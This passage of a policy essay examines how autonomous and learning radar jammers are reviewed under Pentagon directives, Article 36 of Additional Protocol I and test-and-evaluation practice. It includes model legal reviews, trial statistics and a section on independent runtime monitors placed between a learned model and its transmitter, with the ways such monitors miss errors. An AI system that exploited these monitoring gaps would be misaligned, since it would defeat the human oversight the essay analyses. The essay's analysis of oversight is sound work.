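| Jamming is exempt | No senior review. Engineers can check every stored response against the conditions | No senior review, but the service has to show that responses nobody has seen will stay non-lethal and affect only equipment | Apply |
| Jamming is not exempt | Senior review, unless the mode only defends the aircraft from attack under crew supervision | Senior review with the same exception, and much more for the officials to examine | Apply |
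| Jammers are not weapon systems | No senior review | No senior review | Do not apply |

The self-protection exception would help the transport aircraft a good deal, because its crew can switch the jammer off and a missile in flight is certainly a time-critical attack. Blinding a distant search radar less clearly counts as intercepting an attack, since nobody may have fired yet. An escort aircraft that jams radars to open a route for bombers would find it even harder to qualify.

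On every reading, the novelty of the response does not affect whether the exemption applies. This is a serious gap in the case for lighter review, because the long experience with automatic self-protection comes from version A, and a version D jammer would get the same exemption without that record. Supporters can reply that a new signal is still only jamming, and that the worst it can do depends on its power, frequency and location. This reply is good if the approved limits on those things hold and the people who set them considered bystanders.

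### Critics of the definitions

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions combine separate categories and should be tightened without rewriting the directive. For example, they put a jammer with a fixed list in the same category as one that learns in combat.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a wider change. It argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, even when a separate drone or missile delivers the force. The proposal concerns lethal weapons, but the same reasoning would cover software that identifies a signal and passes it to a jammer.

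Supporters of lighter review would object that this adds scrutiny to software that transmits nothing. That objection is fair for a receiver that only warns a pilot, but it is weaker for version B, where any mistake comes from the recognition software and a review of the transmitter alone would miss it.

### Speed as a policy

The updated directive must be consistent with NSPM-11's policy section, which directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. It could equally lead to only a modest edit of the directive.

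Critics expect the rules on lethal autonomous weapons to loosen. According to Adevărul, the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours on the last day of UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 pressing for changes to a draft agreement. Negotiators removed requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike and that such systems work predictably and safely. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control.

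In a statement carried by NDTV, the Pentagon responded to such worries by saying that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A jammer that responds to a radar on its own fits that assurance only if jamming is neither a strike nor a critical decision. Supporters of lighter review would argue that it is neither. That is reasonable for a jammer that hides a transport aircraft, but much less so for one that diverts drones over a town.

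Pentagon practice on defence against drones already reflects the argument that delay is dangerous. Many counter-drone systems work by jamming, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to get such equipment to units faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Officials are to issue interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the equipment in operations.

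Corrected counter-drone guidance of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation. Neither account mentions a matching duty for an official who approves a system that later jams the wrong thing. Delay carries a risk that approvers may have ignored in the past. But if only delays and denials create paperwork, officials have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

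The more damaging criticism is that lighter review depends on the ordinary checks that remain without senior review, and those checks may be weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials who work on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, some of those surveyed were at an early stage, and the published account doesn't identify any as a jammer.

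Hegseth replied in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is easy to believe in the case of a crew facing a new missile radar, but he didn't give the argument needed to extend it to a jammer that operates far from any threat to its own side.

### A bill without the exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would remove the general exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. It keeps exceptions for supervised systems that intercept attacks on equipment or people, for unarmed platforms and for systems that aren't weapons. It also excepts cyberspace capabilities that officials reasonably judge non-lethal. An autonomous jammer that does more than defend against attacks would therefore need high-level verification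 before prototyping and again before fielding, even if it only played stored responses.

The bill partly reflects the lighter view by sorting autonomous weapons into two levels according to the risk to human life if they fail. Many jammers would fall in the lower level. But the bill requires review at both levels, so a low rating wouldn't exempt a jammer from any part of the process.

The bill's exceptions also exempt systems from more requirements than the directive's do, covering the bill's testing and legal review provisions as well as high-level verification. Unless other Pentagon rules filled the gap, a self-protection jammer under crew supervision could face less scrutiny than the 2023 directive now requires, while an escort jammer faced more. That division is defensible because the crew's own survival depends on the self-protection jammer, but that jammer still needs testing.

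The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the Republican majority's agreement, put language that largely follows the bill into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these systems work against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress had not yet settled the final defence bill in early October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

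## The case for a legal review of each new autonomous behaviour

Supporters of lighter review accept that a lawyer should check a new jamming mode, but many specialists in weapons law would give that check much more weight. They argue that new software alone can make a lawful jammer unlawful to use in certain places, and that a state should find this out before using the mode in combat.

### The duty in Article 36

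The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Hardly any jammer would be unlawful in all circumstances, so a useful review usually lists the places and situations in which crews may not use the jammer.

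The duty of legal review starts long before a new behaviour is fielded. The international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, expects a light check while a state is studying an idea and a fuller one during development. A state that buys equipment must also review it, and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's review. A European air force that bought a self-adapting American jammer would need its own lawyers to examine it, using test data that the manufacturer might not want to share.

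Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 parties to the Protocol and 22 states outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Whether those 22 must still review weapons depends largely on customary law. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) argues that every state must, because a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to find out which weapons are unlawful.

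Buchan explains why it is hard to prove that customary law requires states to review new weapons. So many states have joined Additional Protocol I that few remain whose behaviour could show that states feel bound independently of the treaty. International courts have sometimes accepted very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and the idea of examining new weapons goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But most parties to the Protocol probably don't carry out reviews, and among the states outside it only Israel and the United States are known to do so. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a customary obligation. The United States has said that it does not regard Article 36 of the Protocol as customary law.

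American reviews therefore rest on policy, chiefly the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01 on acquisition and Directive 2311.01 on its law of war programme. The Pentagon set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol.

Buchan thinks Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has joined, also obliges states to check weapons before fielding them, because they can't otherwise keep their promise to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. This duty would be narrower than Article 36, as it would not cover early research or rules outside the law of war. For most jammers the result would be the same. A treaty duty would still matter when a government is in a hurry, because it can rewrite its own policy but not a treaty.

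The European Union's AI Act adds nothing here, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What a reviewer asks

Under the ICRC's guide, a reviewer starts with the weapons that treaties or customary law specifically ban or restrict, such as poison, blinding lasers and landmines. No such ban covers jammers. The reviewer then applies the general rules for all weapons. The rules against unnecessary suffering and lasting environmental damage rarely matter for radio energy, so the important one is the ban on means of warfare that are indiscriminate by nature. A jammer whose direction, power and duration engineers can control will normally pass, but one that can only jam a whole region at once might not, if lawyers treat its use as an attack.

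The reviewer also has to consider how forces expect to use the equipment, because the same weapon may pass for one use and fail for another. Commanders apply the rules on proportionality and precautions in the field, but the reviewer asks whether the equipment would make those rules harder to follow, and attaches conditions if so. For cases that no existing rule covers, the guide adds the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which lawyers call the Martens clause. Buchan thinks the clause only helps to interpret other rules, but this disagreement matters little for a jammer.

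A reviewer need only consider normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. This is easy for a jammer with stored responses, but version C will compose responses that nobody has seen. The reviewer should therefore count any response that the approved limits allow as expected. Otherwise a state could approve the mode after examining a few typical responses, then call a harmful one an unforeseeable accident even though its own engineers had made it possible.

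### Weapon, means or method

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether a new jamming mode needs a review at all.

Lawyers widely accept that a weapon is an instrument that forces can use to conduct attacks. Most jamming is not an attack in the legal sense, so a jammer that only blinds search radars might not count as a weapon under this definition. National definitions can be wider, and a jammer easily fits two examples quoted in the ICRC's guide. A 2005 Australian instruction covers instruments used to "destroy, injure, defeat or threaten", and a definition proposed within the Pentagon includes devices intended to disable property.

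Buchan uses the definition of "means" in McClelland's *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003), which includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. An escort jammer that opens a route for bombers clearly qualifies. A self-protection jammer on a supply flight is more doubtful, since it helps the aircraft survive but may add little to offensive capability. Buchan also includes AI systems that help people choose targets, even when a person makes the final decision. That would cover recognition software that passes a radar's location to a missile crew.

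A method is a way of using a weapon or means, and new software is most likely to fall into this category. When engineers load version C into a jammer that used to run version A, the antenna, transmitter and maximum power can stay the same, but the system now composes its own responses. One of Buchan's examples of a method is the denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a server with requests until it can't serve anyone else. Jamming does something similar to a radio receiver, though Buchan doesn't draw the comparison.

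The treaty's history also favours a wide reading. Government experts who met before the negotiations were already concerned about electronic warfare and battlefield automation, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025). These concerns don't settle the meaning of the final text, but they make it hard to argue that jamming was too remote from the drafters' minds to be covered.

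There are good arguments against reading the Protocol to require a review of every new behaviour. Buchan limits methods to the "structural" use of a weapon, as opposed to the tactics and procedures that troops choose in the field. Article 82 of the Protocol already addresses those choices by requiring legal advisers to be available to commanders. The ICRC's guide does include tactics and counter-measures among methods, but it isn't binding. Workload is also a problem, because the US Air Force could hardly update its threat libraries within hours if each new entry counted as a new method.

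These arguments succeed against reviewing each response, but not against reviewing each new mode. A response that a jammer composes once over one town is a tactic, whereas a decision to let a whole fleet of jammers compose responses without approval is structural in any ordinary sense. Buchan also treats an existing system as new after a material change, for example when defensive software gains the ability to pursue intruders into enemy networks. The move from version A to version C seems at least as large a change.

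In *Article 36*, a book chapter on AI that supports military decisions, Klonowska (2022) proposes a stricter filter, requiring a review only if an item makes the law of war harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. Version C on an escort aircraft probably meets all four criteria. On the transport aircraft it may fail the last one, although the danger to a nearby airliner is the same. Goussac and Liivoja's Lieber Institute post supports a functional approach, under which lawyers ask whether international law regulates what a system does. That approach suits jammers better, because the risk to bystanders doesn't depend on whether the crew is attacking or escaping.

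### What four states review

Little has been published about how countries carry out these legal reviews. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) collected descriptions of review procedures from nine countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States.

The British description is the most specific about software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists data links and software that processes target data among the things that need a review, and adds that novel uses of existing equipment may need one. The ministry's lawyers also write "non-reviews", which record why a piece of equipment doesn't need a review. They might write one for a new tactical radio. Officials could argue that an EW receiver is more like either the radio or the targeting software.

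The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of new or materially modified weapons, means and methods before they enter service. Australia's published position, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, accepts that a cyber capability can sometimes fall into one of those categories. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapon systems from their inception through service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require that much.

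According to Klonowska, the German defence ministry considers methods of warfare to include plans, concepts and doctrines for operations that counter or interfere with those of an enemy. Jamming plainly interferes with an enemy's operations, though the ministry may not have been considering radio interference.

| State | What it reviews | Closest it comes to naming EW or software |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods in general | A proposed definition includes devices meant to disable property, and Directive 3000.09 covers non-kinetic force |
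| United Kingdom | Weapons, means and methods, and some novel uses of existing equipment | Names software that processes target data |
| Australia | New or materially modified weapons, means and methods | Accepts that cyber capabilities can qualify |
| Germany | Weapons, means and methods, including plans and doctrines | Includes operations that interfere with an enemy's |

None of these definitions mentions electronic warfare, so whether they cover a jammer depends on how reviewers interpret general terms. In the United States, lawyers would most likely review version C as a modification of an existing weapon. If a US service decided that jammers aren't weapons, it would lose its main reason to review the mode. British, Australian and German lawyers would still have to ask whether the mode was a means or method of warfare, so their rule is safer for equipment whose legal classification is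 unclear.

### A model review of version C

Suppose an air force wants to load version C into the jammers on its transport aircraft for wartime supply flights. The lawyer first has to define what is under review: this mode, used for self-protection on this aircraft, with one version of the software and one set of approved limits. The same software on an escort aircraft would need a separate review because its crew would use it differently.

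No treaty bans the equipment, so the review mostly concerns its likely effects. Under the ICRC's guide, reviewers should examine a weapon's accuracy and failure rates, the area it covers, and whether people can limit its effects in space and time. For version C, reviewers request this information from the engineers.

| Question | Evidence the lawyer needs | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Can the mode aim at military emitters only? | Error rates on civilian radars, including types that were missing from its training data | Warn the crew and transmit nothing when the identification is uncertain |
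| Can people limit its effects? | Measurements of how far the interference reaches at each permitted power level, and proof that it stops on time | Lower ceilings near towns and borders |
| Can it break its approved limits? | A description of the software that enforces them, and proof that the part composing responses can't alter it | No use after a change to the enforcing software until a lawyer has seen it |
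| Could it pose as a protected sender? | A comparison of the signals it can produce with medical, distress and civil aviation signals | No deceptive responses at all if the engineers can't rule this out |
| Can the crew stop it? | Trials with ordinary crews under a realistic workload | A trained crew member supervises the mode and can switch it off |

Suppose the trials show that the mode mistakes a civilian radar for a military one once in 200 encounters over open country, but once in 12 near busy airports, where many signals overlap. An aircraft that meets 24 civilian radars per flight would make about two such mistakes per flight near airports, and about one every eight flights over open country.

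Buchan gives a similar example, an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground. He would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to conditions in which it works. Here the lawyer could clear version C for open country and restrict it to stored responses within a set distance of listed airports.

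To answer the legal question, the lawyer needs to know both how often errors occur and what each one does. Losing the radar picture for three seconds may hardly affect an airport, but losing it for 30 seconds during a busy approach could be dangerous. The lawyer and the jammer's engineers need someone who knows air traffic control to help them judge that, and for this reason the ICRC's guide states that reviewers are expected to consult experts from several fields.

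Britain's procedure has a useful safeguard for unfamiliar technology. The reviewing lawyer lists the trial data in footnotes and sends the draft to the procurement team to check that it describes the system correctly. A second lawyer must then approve the draft. A lawyer who thought that version C only picked from stored responses, as version B does, would probably learn of the mistake during these checks.

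If the engineers can't show how the mode treats unfamiliar civilian radars, the lawyer should count that against the mode. Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts and suggests restricting systems when they can't meet it. The state could confine the system to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or keep it under direct human control. Direct control would make version C wait for the crew, which may be too slow against a missile. If no restriction is enough, the state can't field the mode.

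### Secrecy, few reviewers and systems that learn

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, objected that states don't have to publish their reviews, that no international body checks them and that there are no agreed standards for them. It argued that national reviews are not enough to deal with lethal autonomous weapons, because governments are likely to interpret the law narrowly and reach inconsistent results. The objection about secrecy is especially strong for EW. A review of version C would list the signals that version misreads and the places where crews have to restrict it, and both lists would be very useful to an enemy.

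States can disclose their review procedures without publishing the results. According to the ICRC's guide, Article 84 of the Protocol requires parties to share their procedures with one another. Britain hosted fourteen states at a forum on reviews in 2015, and Denmark published its regulation in 2018. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva that March at which government experts presented their national practice. These disclosures don't let an outsider check a particular jammer, but neither does the Pentagon's senior review. Secrecy is a better reason to have independent reviewers inside government than to drop the review. British reviewers, for example, work outside the chains of command of the army, navy and air force.

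Few states review weapons. Nine had confirmed their procedures to the ICRC by 2006, and Jevglevskaja later found at least twenty with some process, including states outside the Protocol. India has been sceptical about reviews in general, and China and Brazil have doubted their usefulness for autonomous weapons. An ICRC account of a panel on the subject mentions governments that fear for their arms exports. Article 36 is therefore a weak worldwide restraint on autonomous jammers, and a careful state may face an opponent that reviews nothing, though it still has its own duty to review.

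Learned behaviour is a more serious problem. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system performed well in tests, its record may be "more luck than judgement". The system's training data may also be incomplete or biased, and an enemy may manipulate its inputs. Goussac and Liivoja similarly say that without an explanation, it may be difficult or even impossible to judge a system's reliability and foresee the consequences of using it.

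For version C, a lawyer can partly avoid this problem by reviewing the limits instead of the responses. That works for a fixed ban on certain frequencies, but not for a limit that depends on the unexplained model recognising a civilian radar.

The problem is worse for version D, whose model may change during its first flight. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that reviews can restrict a system to circumstances where it complies with the law predictably and reliably. For a jammer that learns in flight, the obvious restriction is to switch off the learning until people have examined what it changed. That turns version D into version C during each mission and gives up some of its advantage against an opponent who adapts quickly.

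Lawyers can also join the work earlier. Copeland promotes an Australian initiative called Lawful by Design, which would raise legal questions before engineers make the main design decisions, according to Australian Defence Magazine. A lawyer consulted then could ask for limits that don't depend on the model's output. Such limits may be expensive to add later. But even a well-informed lawyer who joins early depends on the engineers' trials for most of the facts in the review, and may not notice that a trial was too easy.

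## The case for approval within tested limits

Many of the test engineers who run the trials that a reviewing lawyer depends on think version C should be approved to act freely within set limits, because nobody can examine every response it might compose. They would first prove that it can't leave those limits, then monitor it in service.

Pilots have long worked within tested limits. Test pilots find out what speeds, heights and turns an aircraft can stand, and ordinary pilots may then fly any manoeuvre inside those limits without asking permission. This works for wings because the load on a wing usually changes smoothly with speed, so engineers can test a few points and infer what happens between them. They can't rely on this when a jammer uses a learned model, which may identify two similar radars correctly and get a third, halfway between them, wrong. Approving such a jammer within tested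 limits therefore requires many more trials, and a way of stopping it that doesn't depend on the model.

### The directive's testing rules

Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is the part of American policy closest to this view. It applies however a service buys the system, even if the system is exempt from senior review. Engineers must check the hardware and software against the design, and testers must then try the system in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. If the system uses AI, they must also confirm that people can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

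The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines emergent behaviour as unexpected patterns that arise when simple components interact and that nobody programmed. Suppose two transport aircraft fly together, both with version C. Each jammer receives the other's signal, classifies it as new and hostile, and responds, so they jam each other throughout the flight. Neither jammer is faulty, and trials with one aircraft would never reveal the problem. Testers can't write a test for a behaviour they haven't imagined, but the manual suggests searching for it by feeding the system random and unexpected inputs and working systematically through combinations of conditions.

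The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in the system without giving a figure. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive allows some failures, because it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. A tester who insists on a jammer that never errs is demanding more than the policy requires.

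The rules for later changes rely on two technical terms. An operating state is one or more variables that reflect the system's status. A state transition matrix shows which states the system can move between. A simple matrix for version C could look like this, where "silent" means that the jammer still warns the crew but transmits nothing.

| From | To listening | To stored response | To composed response | To silent |
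|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | – | Yes | Inside the approved area | Yes |
| Stored response | Yes | – | Inside the approved area | Yes |
| Composed response | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Silent | After a crew reset | No | No | – |

If engineers add a state, such as one in which the jammer coordinates with other aircraft, testers must examine how the system behaves in it. An update could also leave the states unchanged but let the jammer go from silent straight back to composing responses without the crew. This would change only one cell of the matrix, but it would remove the crew's control over restarting. Under Section 3, a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

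The definitions fit version D poorly because the text supports two readings of "status". If "status" includes the contents of the learned model, anything the jammer learns in flight creates a new operating state, and testers could never keep up. If it means only the mode the jammer is in, the model could change completely without triggering a test.

### A test plan for version C

No public document sets out a test plan for a jammer like version C. The table shows one possible plan, with the tests ordered to expose the fewest people to a mistake. The signatories are based on general American practice and would vary between services.

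| Stage | Entry condition | What testers measure | Stopping rule | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | A defined mission and a preliminary legal review | Whether each limit has a pass-or-fail test | Testers disagree about how to test a limit | Programme manager, operational commander and lawyer |
| Hazard analysis | Signed limits | How bad each hazard is and how much control the software has over it | A serious hazard has no safeguard outside the learned model | Programme manager for lower risks, senior acquisition officials for higher ones |
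| Simulation | A frozen software version and a simulator that matches recorded signals | Identification errors in each kind of surroundings, and attempts to break limits | A forbidden transmission gets through | Head of developmental testing |
| Laboratory hardware | A clean simulation of the same version | Power, cut-off time, and behaviour with failed or falsified sensors | The jammer transmits after a cut-off | Head of developmental testing and safety engineer |
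| Instrumented range | Laboratory results and clearance to jam | How far the interference spreads, against the prediction | Interference leaves the cleared area, or air traffic control objects | Test director and range commander |
| Silent running | Range results and a working older system | What version C would have transmitted, and at whom | It would have jammed more civilian emitters than the limit allows | Independent operational testers and the wing commander |
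| Restricted live use | Final legal review, any senior review and trained crews | Cut-offs, reports of interference, and how well the aircraft is protected | One unintended engagement, or any software change | Commander of the operation |

Testable limits are hard to write. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. For example, "avoid harm to civilian aviation" is a good aim but too vague to serve as a limit. A more useful limit would be "never transmit on landing-system frequencies", which a laboratory can check quickly.

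The directive refers programmes to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, for hazard analysis. The standard normally ranks a hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and its worst category, catastrophic, includes any death. Engineers have long records of how often a given bolt breaks but none for new software, so for software the standard considers, instead of likelihood, how much control the program has and whether anything can step in before harm occurs. Version C could blind an approach radar while an airliner descends through cloud, so it would get the most thorough treatment, with analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, followed by in-depth safety tests. Reading the code helps little with a learned model, because its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, so the plan stops when a serious hazard has no safeguard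 outside the model.

Simulation is the only stage cheap enough for thousands of trials. The manual requires operational testers to hold back test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. Without that rule, a developer could tune the model until it passed. The simulator's weakness is that it contains only the civilian radars its designers thought to include.

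In the laboratory, engineers can connect the jammer to test equipment by cable, so its signals don't escape into the air. They can unplug its sensors and feed it a false position. They also need to repeat some of the simulated trials, because shrinking or converting a model to fit the aircraft's computer can change how it performs.

### Permission to jam during a test

Jamming on a range needs permission because radio energy travels beyond the range's boundary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) set rules for electronic attack during tests, training and exercises in the United States and Canada, though later editions of the manual may have replaced them. A contractor may jam only under a US military contract, so a company without one can't test a jammer in the open air by this route. The contractor must use equipment that the government owns or has contracted for, and must keep the approved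 clearance on file. A resident military representative must be available to help with the rules and the clearance.

Air traffic controllers can also interrupt a test. In the United States, controllers say "stop buzzer", followed by the frequency band, and the jamming is supposed to end.

These precautions leave a gap in the evidence. In the earlier example, version C made far more mistakes near busy airports. Nobody will give permission to jam beside one, so range tests can't reproduce the surroundings where the jammer performs worst.

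Silent running fills part of that gap. Version C flies on real supply missions and decides what it would transmit, but its transmitter stays disconnected while the older jammer protects the aircraft. Engineers later compare its decisions with what the emitters turned out to be. They learn a great deal about identification errors but almost nothing about whether the responses work, because enemy radar operators have no signal to react to.

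Restricted live use comes last and should have an expiry date. The commander might allow version C for a month on two routes over open country, with a crew member ready to switch it off. Even this limited use counts as fielding, so officials must finish the final legal review and any senior review before it begins.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose version C meets 300 civilian radars in trials and jams none of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so. Testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any number of clean trials *n*, the upper bound *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small rates is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

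Even if the system jammed only 1 in 1,000 of the civilian radars it met, the transport in the earlier example, which met 24 per flight, would jam one about every 42 flights. A squadron flying ten such missions a day would jam one about every four days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long each incident lasts and what the airport can do meanwhile, and the number of trials doesn't measure either.

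Good systems can also fail this test. If a jammer really fails once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than the requirement, it still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. One failure doesn't prove the jammer is bad, but testers then need about 4,700 trials in all, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Programme managers who don't know this in advance will be tempted to find a reason not to count the failure.

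The arithmetic holds only if the trials are representative and independent, and real trials often are neither. A mode that errs once in 200 encounters over open country has about a 22% chance of passing 300 trials there without a failure. Its record would look excellent even if it erred once in 12 encounters near airports. Testers therefore need a separate count for each kind of surroundings. With ten kinds and a standard of 1 in 1,000 for each, they need about 30,000 trials.

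Test conditions matter when one service relies on another's results. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone equipment requires approval officials to use test results that another service has already accepted, to speed approval for commanders who face the same threat. This saves time when the surroundings also match, but a jammer's clean test record on the open sea is weak evidence that it will be safe to use beside a city.

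Test encounters can also easily fail to be independent. Silent running on 125 flights would produce 3,000 encounters, but an aircraft that flies the same route each day meets the same radars. If version C identifies a radar correctly on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second success adds little evidence. The 3,000 encounters might then provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

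Some statisticians would use earlier evidence, such as simulation results or the record of a previous version, to reduce the number of flights needed. That is reasonable if the earlier evidence resembles the new conditions, but someone has to judge how closely it does, and people on a programme that is behind schedule will tend to overestimate the resemblance.

### Why a software change can void the count

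The 3,000 clean trials cover only one version of the jammer's software. If engineers alter it, the version on the aircraft has had no trials. A repair can introduce a new fault, so testers who carry the old count forward will claim more confidence than the evidence supports.

When engineers change conventional software, they can often avoid repeating most of the tests. They keep safety-critical functions separate from the rest, show that the change can't affect them, and rerun only the relevant tests. But retraining a model can change all of it at once. A new example meant to correct how the model treats one radar may change how it treats forty others. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, according to the Department of Defense manual.

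Section 3 requires testers to confirm that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, a newer instruction that took effect in September 2026 links operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver new software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that programmes must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. With those records, testers can at least tell which version of a jammer produced which results. Automation can repeat thousands of simulations overnight but not 125 flights, so a force that updates its jammers weekly will rely on simulation for nearly all its evidence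 about the current version.

### A monitor outside the model

The strongest part of the engineers' case is a safeguard that keeps working when the model changes. They would put a simple, separate device between the model and the transmitter to block any transmission outside the approved limits. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and it is among the methods in the 2025 Department of Defense guidebook. F-16s have a similar system that detects an imminent crash into the ground and briefly takes control from the pilot, whatever the reason for the dive.

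The monitor is easier to verify because its job is much smaller. According to Haigh, one radio transceiver has more than 1,000 controllable parameters. If each had only two settings, the number of possible combinations would be more than 300 digits long, and the learned part has to choose among them in response to signals that nobody can list in advance. The monitor only checks a few quantities, such as frequency, power, duration and the aircraft's position, against fixed values. Engineers can test every boundary, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the monitor never lets a forbidden frequency through. When they retrain the learned part, the monitor doesn't change, and most of the evidence about it still applies.

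The monitor has to be independent of the learned part to be trusted. If the two share a processor, one crash can disable both. If the monitor relies on the jammer's own report of what is being transmitted, it will accept a false report, so it needs its own measurement at the antenna.

Limits based on position are particularly difficult to enforce in electronic warfare because an enemy can falsify satellite navigation signals. A limit such as "stored responses only near this airport" works only if the monitor has the aircraft's correct position. The monitor therefore needs a second source of position and a rule to block composed responses whenever the two sources disagree.

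Other errors would get past even a perfect monitor. Version C could direct a permitted response at permitted power toward a civilian radar that isn't on any list. It could divert a drone onto a town while staying within its frequency limits, and the monitor would miss this because it measures the transmission, not where the drone lands. Six aircraft could each stay below the power ceiling but together blind a radar that none of them would affect alone.

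Each intervention by the monitor also puts the crew at risk. If it blocks a response while a missile is on its way, the jammer should fall back on stored responses that people have already checked, because silence could kill the crew. Testers therefore have to count both the forbidden transmissions that the monitor allows and the lawful ones that it blocks. A commander who hears only about the first kind of error may end up with a monitor that rarely allows a forbidden transmission but blocks responses the aircraft needs for protection.

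### Testing a jammer that learns

The monitor also helps with version D, but the trial count doesn't, because the trials tested a model that may change during the first flight. Haigh would instead validate the learning process. As well as accuracy, she would measure how much data the system needs, how fast it learns, how well it handles unexpected situations, whether it can estimate its own confidence, and how its performance holds up over time.

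Testers could start 300 identical copies of version D in simulation and give each a different series of signals, representing different tours of duty. If all 300 resulting models are acceptable, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such histories produce a bad model. The workload is heavy, because testing each copy against the 1 in 1,000 standard would take 3,000 simulated encounters, or 900,000 in all.

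The phrase "such histories" raises a harder problem. Once an enemy starts feeding the jammer misleading signals, the sample no longer represents the histories the jammer will encounter. Testers can add hostile histories of their own, but only the kinds they think of.

Haigh describes a design that would narrow the problem. Engineers train a large network before the mission and freeze all but a small final part, which the system retrains in flight. She proposes this because a large network can't learn from a single example in the air, and combat may not provide a second one. The design should also make testing easier, because far fewer parameters can change, so testers can explore the possible results more thoroughly.

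Official procedures haven't reached this point. The 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and expressly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Haigh's account of cognitive EW makes reinforcement learning part of the in-flight loop. The manual therefore excludes the most likely design for version D, and may also exclude version C if engineers used reinforcement learning to train it before delivery. The manual is due to be updated once test procedures mature.

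### Guidance and staff since 2023

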